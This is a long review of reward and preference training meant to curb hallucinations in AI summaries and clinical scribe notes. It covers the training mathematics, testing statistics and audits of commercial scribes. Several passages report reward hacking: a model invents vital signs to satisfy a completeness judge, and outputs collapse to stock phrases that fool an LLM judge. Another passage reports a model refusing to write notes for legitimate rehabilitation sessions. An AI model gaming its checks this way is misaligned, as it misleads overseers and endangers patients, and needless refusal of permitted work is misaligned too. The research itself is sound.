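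The method seems to work on the developers' own tests. Refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against doctors' criteria, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. In a separate comparison, a fixed penalty reduced hallucinations by a similar amount but severely lowered the HealthBench score. However, the checker compares claims with medical literature, not with a patient's record. It could pass "Non-smoker" or "Chest clear" as medically unremarkable even if nobody had said so.

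### Making quality conditional on faithfulness

*HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order of the two goals. If a detector finds no hallucinations in an answer, the answer gets 1 point plus a reward for good writing. Otherwise it gets no writing reward, only a penalty equal to the share of its text that the detector flags.

They tested Qwen3-4B on summaries of 831 documents, and on general and creative tasks where a judge compares its answers with another model's.

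| Training | Summaries flagged as hallucinated | General tasks won | Creative tasks won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 11.2% | 17.0% |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 5.3% | 9.7% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 11.5% | 43.4% |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 5.6% | 28.8% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 12.4% | 27.5% |

The hallucination reward alone and HARPO differed by three hallucinated summaries out of 831, and HARPO did much better on the other tasks. The conditional reward may not be the main reason for HARPO's results, though, because HARPO also begins with mostly creative tasks and gradually moves to tasks that require faithfulness. When the researchers kept the conditional reward but mixed the tasks at random, the model hallucinated in 4.09% of summaries, slightly more than with a plain average of the two rewards. They ran each experiment once.

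The same detector supplied the reward and scored the results. On a separate set of summaries with human labels, it caught only 61% of those that contained hallucinations, so the true hallucination rates after training are probably higher than those in the table.

### Do summaries and clinical notes behave the same way?

Much of this evidence comes from question answering, where a model can refuse or choose a safer subtopic. A summariser has a fixed source, and a scribe that returned no note would be useless, but either can still leave things out.

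FACTS Grounding, one of the four tests that Wang, Yang and colleagues used, requires answers based on a long document supplied with the question, a task similar to summarising. The figures below are averages of two judges' verdicts.

| Reward | Qwen: fully supported | Qwen: coverage | Qwen: statements | Llama: fully supported | Llama: coverage | Llama: statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.44 | 0.60 | 9.5 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 18.4 |
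| Support only | 0.81 | 0.43 | 4.6 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 7.4 |
| Support, checklist | 0.61 | 0.72 | 13.8 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 16.5 |
| Checklist only | 0.25 | 0.85 | 28.4 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 32.2 |

The support-only reward again produced shorter and less complete answers. Brevity alone could explain much of its apparent success. If errors were independent, cutting Llama's answers from 18.4 statements to 7.4 would raise the share of answers without errors from 0.37 to about 0.67, even if no statement became more reliable. Errors tend to cluster, so the real effect is probably smaller. Brevity can't explain the mixed reward's result, because its answers were nearly as long as before. For Llama, the mixed reward matched the support-only reward on support and covered far more, so support and completeness need not conflict.

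Summaries of ordinary documents show part of the same pattern. When Yu, Jiang and colleagues used the hallucination reward alone, summaries quickly became shorter, but nobody measured which facts were lost. Raters saw no loss of key content in Roit and colleagues' shorter summaries, but those were only one sentence long and had few secondary points to lose. The problem is milder in speech recognition, where deletions rose when Amazon's training removed insertions.

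Padding appears in summaries too. *SUMONE* (2026) trains a model to summarise an AI agent's past activity. It rewards precision and recall but subtracts a length penalty, because the quality score alone could favour summaries that keep most of the original. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that summaries in early trials reached up to five times the target length until the team began to reward the right number of tokens.

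For consultation notes, the experiments described earlier all gave the model some incentive to be complete, so they don't show the effect of penalising unsupported content alone. They do show that a model rewarded for completeness can avoid padding its notes. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* trained a model on an F1 score for medical concepts. This might have encouraged it to list every plausible concept, although adding a concept that the reference note lacks lowers the score. Its notes stayed at about 295 words, close to those of competing systems, and its concept precision (0.59) remained above its recall (0.54). A judge found that 0.08% of the larger model's claims were hallucinated. But these figures come from synthetic consultations, and there is no hallucination rate for the same model before reinforcement learning.

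Rewards for completeness have a more dangerous side effect in clinical notes, where they can lead a model to invent vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to satisfy an automatic judge of completeness, which gave credit for recorded vital signs even when they were invented. The researchers had another model revise the judge's instructions after seeing eight notes with reference scores. When these were typical notes from the untrained model, the revision did not correct the flaw, and the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% after training.

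They then chose the eight notes differently, sampling from a model that had already trained against the faulty judge and giving extra weight to its rarer outputs. This time the revised instructions addressed the inventions, and after training only 1.0% of notes had three or more. GPT-5.6 scored the notes in place of physicians, so the experiment doesn't show how well doctors would have caught the problem.

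*MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to update a summary as new text arrives, found a similar effect in conversations. When models were rewarded only for including enough information, 6.48% of the results contained contradictions, compared with 4.27% when the reward also covered consistency and performance on the final task.

### How many omissions is one invention worth?

Any reward that counts both inventions and omissions weights them against each other, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately. Under claim F1, removing the invention from note A would raise its score by 0.04, and adding one of the missing facts would raise it by 0.05, so an omission lowers the score slightly more than an invention. A common variant, $F_{0.5}$, gives more weight to precision, so removing the invention would raise the score more (0.07) than adding a fact would (0.03). But $F_{0.5}$ also nearly doubles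 the gain from the padding in note C, so changing the weights can't replace a rule about relevance.

The mixture $0.5G + 0.5C$ weighs unsupported sentences against omissions in a stranger way. The first unsupported sentence lowers the score by 0.5, more than the 0.4 lost by leaving out every required point. A second unsupported sentence doesn't lower it any further. This weighting may be tolerable for training on general questions, but few doctors would agree that it reflects what matters in a note.

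Developers now usually make this choice by picking a formula, or leave it to another model. Wang, Yang and colleagues had language models write their checklists. *Baichuan-M3* gives medical experts a larger role. Its separate clinical criteria carry weights from −10 to 10. When a program finds the model exploiting these criteria, it proposes new ones, and the experts decide whether to accept them.

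The clinicians who will use the notes seem better placed than developers to set the rate, and they would probably set it differently for different documents. A doctor who has just finished a consultation may spot that "Chest clear" is false when signing the note, but would have to remember the penicillin rash unprompted to notice that it is missing. The next doctor cannot detect either error, and the patient bears the consequences. The vital-signs experiment suggests that clinicians should also look at notes from a model already trained on the proposed reward, because the original model's typical notes may not show what the reward encourages.

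Severity should count as well. A missing penicillin allergy can lead to a dangerous prescription, whereas a missing remark about the weather harms nobody. Suppose a correct statement is worth $v$ and an unsupported one costs $c$. Including the statement then pays, on average, only if its chance of being supported is above

$$\frac{c}{v + c}$$

If the penalty for a wrong statement equals the reward for a correct one, the model should include a statement only when it is more than 50% likely to be correct. If the penalty for an invented dose is nine times the reward for a correct one, that threshold rises to 90%. For an allergy that was unclear in the audio, the threshold could be much lower, because missing a real allergy is so dangerous. The best output is then often "possible penicillin allergy, please check", but a reward that only sorts statements into supported and unsupported gives the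 model little reason to write it.

There are good reasons to keep severity weights simple. Clinicians will disagree about fine gradations, and a model could become careless about facts with low weights. Automatic checks may also be least reliable for the most serious errors. To save time, *Baichuan-M3* reuses earlier verdicts for claims with similar meanings, and its developers acknowledge that this can treat two different doses as the same claim. Clinicians could more easily agree on heavier penalties for a few kinds of error, such as those in allergies, doses and examination findings, and a checker could compare the exact values in these with the transcript.

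## Why does a penalty not bring errors to zero?

A penalty makes unsupported statements rarer, but they all remain possible in the solution to the usual training objective. Those that the detector misses may hardly become rarer.

### The ideal solution

For one source $x$, training with a KL penalty maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

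where $\pi$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $r$ the reward. To find the best possible $\pi$, define a new model

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

in which $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r = \beta \log \pi^* - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r$ in the objective cancels the reference model and leaves

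$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

Training can't change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best model is $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026) proves this result using only that property of the divergence in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and Rafailov and colleagues build DPO on the same formula.

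This change, called exponential tilting, multiplies the probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. A large penalty makes the multiplier tiny, but no finite penalty makes it zero, so the ideal model can still write anything that the reference model could. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so a finite penalty is evidence that can make an output very unlikely without ruling it out.

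### From one statement to a whole note

Suppose that at each point in a note the model chooses between a supported and an unsupported statement. The reference model picks the unsupported one with probability $q = 0.05$, and the reward subtracts $c$ whenever the model does so. After ideal training, the rate is

$$q' = \frac{q\, e^{-c/\beta}}{1 - q + q\, e^{-c/\beta}}$$

If $c/\beta = 3$, then $e^{-3}$ is about 0.05 and the rate falls from 5% to 0.26%.

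Now suppose the detector always misses the same fifth of the errors, such as examination findings that sound routine. These missed errors make up 1% of all statements and carry no penalty. The penalty shrinks the other errors from 4% to about 0.2%. After rescaling, the error rate is $0.0120/0.9620$, or 1.25%, nearly five times as high as with a perfect detector.

Small error rates add up over a document. If a note has 60 statements, each with an independent probability $q'$ of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is $1 - (1 - q')^{60}$. The table gives the results for different penalties.

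| $c/\beta$ | Unsupported statements, perfect detector | Notes with an error | Unsupported statements, a fifth missed | Notes with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 5% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 68% | 2.5% | 79% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 14.5% | 1.25% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.013% | 0.8% | 1.05% | 47% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 1.04% | 47% |

Doubling the penalty from 3 to 6 nearly eliminates faulty notes when the detector is perfect. With the flawed detector, it lowers their share only from 53% to 47%, and larger penalties don't lower it further.

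False alarms raise the remaining error rate. If the detector always flags a tenth of the supported statements, an unlimited penalty removes those too, and 1.16% of the remaining statements are unsupported.

### Random misses and blind spots

A larger penalty can make up for errors the detector misses at random. If the detector had a one-in-five chance of missing any given error, every unsupported statement would still receive 80% of the penalty on average. The rate of unsupported statements would fall to 0.48% at $c/\beta = 3$, and raising the penalty by a quarter would bring it down to 0.26%. A larger penalty can't make up for a blind spot, where the detector misses the same errors every time.

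Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO without the KL penalty, using a checker that makes random errors. The outcome depends on $J$, the share of good outputs the checker accepts minus the share of bad outputs it accepts. Bad outputs eventually die out if $J$ is positive, however noisy the checker is, but take over if $J$ is negative.

Errors would disappear only after endless training, and in practice training stops well before that. If the checker sometimes rejects good outputs, the share of bad ones eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the length of training, so halving it takes twice as long. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report results from Rad's team on programming tasks in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers. With $J = 0.3$, the model scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false alarms and 14.6 when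 most were misses, compared with 20.8 for accurate rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that with a KL penalty the process settles at a level that depends on $J$, so longer training may never close the gap.

According to Gupta and Joshi, the kind of error in the reward matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors the model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they cite, a language model used as a judge tended to accept answers that began with certain stock phrases. After training with this judge, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

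Blind spots can also grow as the model changes. In another experiment in the survey, a weak judge scored answers against medical criteria, with only 10.3% false positives when compared with a panel of stronger models. During training, however, the share of newly credited criteria that it had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Yang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar effect by rewarding a model for writing hallucinations that their detector struggled to find.

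A bigger penalty can therefore reduce errors that the detector finds at least some of the time. For errors it never finds, developers need a better detector or a different source of feedback. Occasional use of a trusted checker may not be enough. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, preventing collapse required a trusted checker at every second training step, and even then the model kept producing the text that fooled the faulty checker. Most of their evidence comes from mathematics and code, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the results may not fully apply to clinical notes.

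### How real training differs

The worked example assumes that training reaches the ideal solution for every source, but real training adjusts one network using a limited number of examples. The difference can be large with DPO. Its loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs widens, so if every pair favours the cleaner draft, the ideal penalty has no limit. Yet in the discharge-instruction experiment by Seethakantha and colleagues, training on such pairs removed only two-thirds of the unsupported statements, roughly the effect of $c/\beta = 1.1$ in the formula.

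Contradicted facts did not become rarer. Seethakantha and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors can miss subtle inconsistencies, which may be part of the reason.

Real training can also do better than the formula predicts. In Roit and colleagues' training, the share of news summaries that human raters accepted rose from 27% to 57%. It would have risen to only about 40% if training had just removed the summaries that the researchers' entailment classifier rejected, assuming that the classifier passed every summary the raters accepted. The model seems to have learned something about faithfulness that also reduced errors the classifier missed, although its shorter summaries may account for part of the gain.

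GRPO follows a different formula because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. For a reward of 1 or 0, Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that each round of ideal training multiplies the reference model's odds of failure by $e^{-k}$, where

$$k = \frac{1}{\beta \sqrt{p(1-p) + \varepsilon}}$$

Here $p$ is the success rate after the previous round and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. At a success rate of 50%, $k$ is about $2/\beta$, and at 99% it is about $10/\beta$. The pressure grows as failures become rarer, but $\varepsilon$ keeps it finite. Since rescaling the reward has almost no effect in GRPO, developers who want more pressure have to lower $\beta$. A lower $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model, towards outputs nobody has tested the detector on.

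With ideal training, GRPO would leave almost none of the errors that the detector finds, but in practice it learns only from groups of notes whose rewards differ, and these groups become scarce as errors become rare. If one note in 1,000 has a detectable error, less than 1% of eight-note groups include one.

Errors are also unlikely to be independent. At a rate of 1.25%, a 60-statement note has an average of 0.75 errors. If errors were independent, about 53% of notes would contain at least one. If they always came in threes, perhaps because part of a recording was unclear, only about 22% of notes would contain any, but each of those would have at least three.

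The assumption of one choice per statement also matters because it gives each statement its own penalty. With a perfect detector and $c/\beta = 3$, 51% of notes would still contain an error if the reward instead subtracted a single penalty from any note with at least one error, compared with 14.5% if it penalized each incorrect statement separately.

### How many clean notes show that errors are rare?

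Even if training made errors very rare, it would take a large test to show this. If a share $p$ of notes contain an error, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen notes are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. When a test finds no errors, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Since $\log 0.05$ is about −3, the bound is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

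If reviewers check 300 notes and find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free notes, or 500 hours of work at ten minutes a note. If reviewers find a single error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of notes checked, and they need about 4,700 notes. The expert review of invented comparisons in radiology covered 33 studies, so even if it had found no errors, the error rate could still have been as high as about 9%.

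Counting statements instead of notes gives almost the same upper bound on the share of notes with errors. Fifty error-free notes of 60 statements each contain 3,000 error-free statements, which suggests an error rate below 0.1% per statement if errors are independent. At a rate of 0.1%, 5.8% of notes could still contain an error.

Smaller tests can be nearly uninformative. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests of language models. A run of 520 trials without a failure is only about 1.3 times as likely at a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000 as at 1 in 1,000. Kaur also points out that test cases must resemble those the model will meet in use. Error-free notes from quiet consultations are weak evidence about noisy ones. A retrained model may make different errors, so developers can't simply carry over the count from the previous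 version.

Reviewers also miss errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that it found none. Only 59% of the errors recorded by Hegselmann and colleagues' two annotators were found by both. If the annotators were equally skilled and all their differences were oversights, each missed about a quarter of the errors. A single reviewer would then need around 4,000 clean notes instead of 3,000. Some of the differences were probably matters of opinion, which can instead lead reviewers to flag accurate notes. A reviewer who wrongly flags one note in 100 would flag about 30 of 3,000 accurate notes, and someone would have to check each flag.

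Testing with the detector used in training introduces a more serious bias. In the worked example, a detector with a fixed blind spot finds 80% of the errors before training. Training then removes most of the errors the detector can find and leaves the others. Afterwards, the detector flags 0.21% of statements, although 1.25% are unsupported, so it finds only one error in six. A larger test set would not correct this bias. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers identify the checker used for evaluation separately from the one used in training, and measure the training checker's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

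### What could give firmer guarantees?

Developers can also restrict what the model may write, or check its output before anyone uses it.

The strictest rule is to build the note only from passages copied from the transcript. This gives "Non-smoker" a probability of exactly zero unless someone said it. Copying can still mislead, because a passage taken from the doctor's question about breathlessness could leave out the patient's answer, and a transcription error would be copied into the note. The method also gives up most of what makes a summary useful, such as combining remarks from different parts of a conversation. *Innovation* (2026) proves a related limit for facts learned from training data. In its framework, only a model that never goes beyond its training data can avoid hallucination entirely. The theorem doesn't cover summaries of a supplied document, but letting a summariser rephrase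 involves a similar trade-off.

Another option is to require a citation for every statement. A program can check that the cited part of the transcript exists and that any quoted words appear there, but it can't as easily check that the passage supports the statement. "Chest clear" would have nothing to cite, but "Denies breathlessness" could cite the sentence in which the patient reported being breathless. Some useful statements, such as "no other symptoms mentioned", depend on the whole conversation, so no single passage can support them.

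Hossain, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined citations with a check after generation in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation*, though they aimed to restore omissions. A language model lists the clinical concepts in the transcript and where each appears. A program compares this list with the finished draft, and a model adds a sentence for each missing concept, citing up to two supporting turns of the conversation. For all four models, on both 45 rehabilitation sessions and 40 simulated consultations, the revised notes covered more of the clinicians' notes than the drafts did, by up to 7.1 percentage points when counted by claims.

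The method needs no training, but each note requires building the list of concepts and making two more model calls. It also depends on that list, which the researchers used without filtering out mistakes. They removed the citations before scoring the notes, so the experiment doesn't show whether citations prevented any errors.

Checking for unsupported statements after generation gives the system a second chance to catch them. If a separate checker caught 80% of the errors left in the worked example, independently of the first detector, the rate would fall from 1.25% to about 0.25%. Running the training detector again, with the same blind spot, would lower it only to 1.04%. Independence is hard to achieve, even with several models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes. The gains have been modest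 in practice. Seethakantha and colleagues used two detectors to guide revisions, and revisions guided by the better one removed only about a quarter of the hallucinations. Every check also takes time, and its false alarms can remove correct statements.

The model can also abstain, by leaving a field blank or writing "not discussed". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes "I don't know" among the possible answers in its mathematical analysis of factual errors. Abstaining prevents an invention only if the model can detect when it lacks support, and a model that abstains too readily is of little use. When Hossain and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B instructions written for primary care, it refused to write notes for 28 of the 45 rehabilitation sessions because it did not classify them as valid clinical encounters. The researchers had to add an instruction forbidding refusals. Yang and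 colleagues trained a model to write artificial hallucinations, and it learned to refuse or give meaningless answers, which passed their checks, until they penalised such answers directly.

Developers could use different rules for different parts of a note. A program might accept a dose or an allergy only if it matches a quoted passage, and otherwise leave the field blank for the clinician. The model could write the patient's history more freely. This would keep invented doses out of that field, but it would not catch a dose that the model copied correctly but attached to the wrong drug.

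## How close do tools in use come to exact fidelity?

AI scribes on the market still make errors that could harm patients. In one hospital pilot, doctors found a potentially serious error in about one in 20 draft notes. An audit of three commercial products confirmed at least one error in nearly a third of their notes. Such figures depend heavily on who checks the notes and what they count as an error. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

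### Where exact wording matters

A faithful clinical note doesn't have to repeat the conversation word for word. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, raters often praised the summaries for leaving out parts of the call that the receiving team didn't need. But the model also recorded some drugs as given when the referring doctor had only considered them or had them ready. A receiving team that believed such a note might not give the drug.

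Clinical notes leave little room for rephrasing drug names, doses, allergies, negations, or whether something is planned or has already happened. The table shows errors that Fox and colleagues found in notes from commercial scribes.

| Detail | In the consultation | In the note |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Cetraben, a skin moisturiser | Cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet |
| Dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg, up to four times a day |
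| Allergy | The patient's answer is inaudible | Allergic to aspirin |
| Negation | Knees swollen and red | Patient denies swelling and redness |
| Plan | Heart tracing (ECG) still to be booked | ECG done that day |

The patient with the inaudible answer had chest pain, so the invented allergy could have led doctors to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

Using only words from the conversation doesn't guarantee fidelity. In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the products recorded the splint as fitted. Omitting one word can be just as serious. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a scribe that dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient heard that they had demyelination, the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis.

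Confusing left and right is another one-word error. Fox and colleagues' audit confirmed only four cases, but such errors may be more common where reports mention sides often. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on removing clots from blocked arteries in stroke patients. Naming the wrong side accounted for 45% of the hallucinations, though the models were research systems rather than scribes in use.

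A court transcript has to meet a stricter standard because it records the exact words and who spoke them. "The witness denied signing it" may be a good summary of "I did not sign it", but it is not a transcript. Dropping "not" from that answer would reverse the testimony but barely change the word error rate of a long hearing.

There is little field evidence on legal transcription, and there appears to be no audit of court or police tools comparable to the medical audits. The medical error rates can't be used instead, because they mostly count errors in summaries. Witnesses also pause and talk over lawyers, and models such as Whisper tend to invent speech during pauses.

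### Doctors checking their own drafts

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) provides the best evidence from real appointments. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. They assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. For each kind of error, they rated the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent). The table counts ratings of 4 and 5 as serious.

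| Kind of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a serious error of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Something discussed but wrongly included or attributed | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

Some drafts had more than one kind of error. In total, 19 drafts (5.3%) contained a serious error, and 242 (68%) raised no concerns. The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain when the doctor had not proposed it. If serious errors were equally common in the full set of 7,545 drafts, about 400 drafts would contain one.

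Omissions were more common than hallucinations, but the physicians rated 11% of the omissions as serious, compared with 22% of the hallucinations.

These rates may be too low. The physicians judged the drafts from their own knowledge of the visit, so they could miss errors in details they had forgotten. The survey also counted information as hallucinated only if it was both undiscussed and inaccurate, so an undiscussed "non-smoker" would not count if the patient had never smoked. The rates could also be too high, because the physicians were volunteers who mostly assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested, and they may have been more likely to assess notes with obvious problems. The scribe is now more than two years old.

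### One note in three, or nearly every note?

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. The consultations were recordings with actors, simulated visits or scripts, so no real patients took part. The scribes produced 565 notes because one of them wrote two versions for each consultation.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note for errors in 12 different ways and proposed 13,678 possible errors. The researchers discarded the less important ones, which left 5,898. Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 each tried to refute every one of these, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 errors in 177 notes (31.3%). Several searches could find the same error, so many of the 618 were repeats, and the researchers estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors.

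The rates for the three products were 21%, 40% and 42%. The product with the lowest rate received transcripts instead of audio, so it could not introduce speech recognition errors. None of the products had access to a patient record, which might have prevented some invented names, sexes and dates. Without those errors, the overall rate falls to 24.8%.

The researchers had 1,295 of the proposed errors, from 115 notes, reviewed again under a more lenient instruction to measure how much the counting method mattered. Under the original, strict instruction, the reviewing model was to reject a proposed error if it could reasonably defend the note. Under the lenient one, it was to accept the error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record.

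| Reviewer | Instruction | Proposed errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, plus a third model | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

With the same notes, the paper's title could therefore have been "nearly every note". Using GPT-5.5 alone would have doubled the share of faulty notes, even under the strict instruction.

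Checks by two doctors suggest that the published figure is too low. Without knowing what the models had decided, one doctor upheld 20 of 21 errors that the models had confirmed, and the other upheld all 12 in a separate sample. They also reviewed 13 errors that the models had rejected, and judged all of them to be real. But those 13 came from the more important rejections, and doctors may tend to agree with any error pointed out to them.

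The method also affects which errors appear most common. Omissions made up 23% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier human audits. The models confirmed 32% of the proposed errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of the proposed omissions. A dose either matches the transcript or doesn't, whereas an omission counts as an error only if the missing fact was important enough to include. The models also rejected some omissions because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even if a reader might not look there.

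The results are much closer to those from California when measured by the share of notes with an omission. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor reports 18%. The agreement is reassuring but could be a coincidence, because the two studies looked for errors in very different ways. Fox and his co-authors sell evaluation tools, which gives them an interest in showing that scribes need evaluating. They have released their instructions and the confirmed errors for others to check, but not the scribes' notes.

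### Why 1.47% is not as low as it sounds

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, report the lowest hallucination rate in the published range. They tested 18 combinations of prompts and processing steps, each on 25 mock consultations, producing 450 notes. Two doctors checked every sentence of the notes against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. All seven authors are affiliated with Tortus AI, which makes an AI scribe.

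The notes averaged 29 sentences, so there were 0.42 hallucinated sentences per note. If the hallucinations were independent, about 35% of the notes would contain at least one. The true share can't be above 42%, and it would be lower than 35% if hallucinations clustered in certain notes. Fox and colleagues confirmed an error in 43% of their notes on consultations from the same public collection, though their count includes omissions. The two studies' results may be much closer than 1.47% and 31.3% are.

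The doctors classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is roughly one major hallucination for every five notes. Negations accounted for 56 of the 191.

The omission rate, 3.45%, has a different denominator. It is the share of all transcript sentences that were clinically relevant but missing from the note. Because transcripts include greetings and small talk, the share of relevant sentences left out must be higher. Notes omitted an average of 3.8 relevant sentences each, including 0.6 major omissions.

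Small changes to the prompt had large effects on errors. Between two versions, major hallucinations across 25 notes fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10. The later version included more detailed style guidance and instructions such as recording whether the patient had drug allergies. When the model was instead told to break the transcript into facts before writing, major hallucinations rose to 25. A vendor could therefore change its scribe's error rate considerably with a routine update, without retraining the model.

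### Comparisons with clinicians' notes

Clinicians also make errors, so an AI scribe's error rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. The US Veterans Health Administration compared 11 scribes with 18 clinicians, using recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Physicians, pharmacists and nurses wrote notes from the same recordings as the scribes, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

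The clinicians' notes scored higher for all five visits. The largest gap was for a patient with back pain, at 43.8 against 20.3 out of 50 (HealthDay, 2026). The gaps were smaller for chest pain (42.2 against 34.8) and heart failure (38.4 against 32.8), according to epocrates, a medical reference service.

The recordings were deliberately difficult. NEJM Clinician notes that two had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks. The background noise was in the back pain visit, which had the largest gap, so that gap may mainly reflect poor speech recognition. The scores also measure general quality rather than the number of errors. The scribes fell furthest behind on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

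By contrast, the scribes did better overall in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* and in the study by Palm and colleagues. But clinicians' notes scored higher for accuracy in all three studies.

### Findings from Ontario and England

Before approving scribes for doctors to buy, Ontario's public purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals compared the resulting notes with what the recordings contained. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed their comments on the 20 approved vendors and found problems with all of them:

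- Twelve scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine invented content, such as "no masses found" or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

These figures are shares of vendors, so they don't mean that 60% of notes named the wrong drug. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They signed statements that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, points out that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

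The scoring system did little to exclude inaccurate tools. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. There was no minimum mark for accuracy, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, began looking into AI scribes after people reported errors in their medical records. Its report, *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts that people volunteered. Several of these people described errors that the clinician responsible for checking had missed. One, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in their own summary. The accounts can't be used to estimate an error rate. In the poll, 69% of adults said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the clinician clearly committed to checking the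 content.

### What these rates reveal about preference training

Vendors seldom disclose whether they use preference training. Fox and colleagues could not obtain even a version number for any of the three products they studied. Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026) reports that a University of Edinburgh review of 27 papers raised concerns about how little vendors reveal about their models.

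The error rates in this section therefore show how far tools in use remain from exact fidelity, not how well preference training works. A scribe that makes many errors may have had no such training, or may have had it and still transcribe drug names incorrectly. Its errors could also come from the prompt, as the experiments by Asgari and colleagues show. Isolating the effect of preference training would require running versions of the same scribe with and without it on the same recordings. Vendors could do this easily, but outside researchers usually can't.

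### Does human review catch the errors?

Health services mostly rely on clinicians to correct the drafts. NHS England tells users to check every note before adding it to the record and makes them responsible for its accuracy. Britain's regulator does not class a scribe as a medical device if it summarises consultations for a clinician to review. According to Fox and colleagues, that decision depends on the clinician's review. Ontario's doctors had guidelines on checking notes but didn't have to confirm that they had checked them. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that the software require this confirmation, although it wouldn't show how carefully a doctor had read the note.

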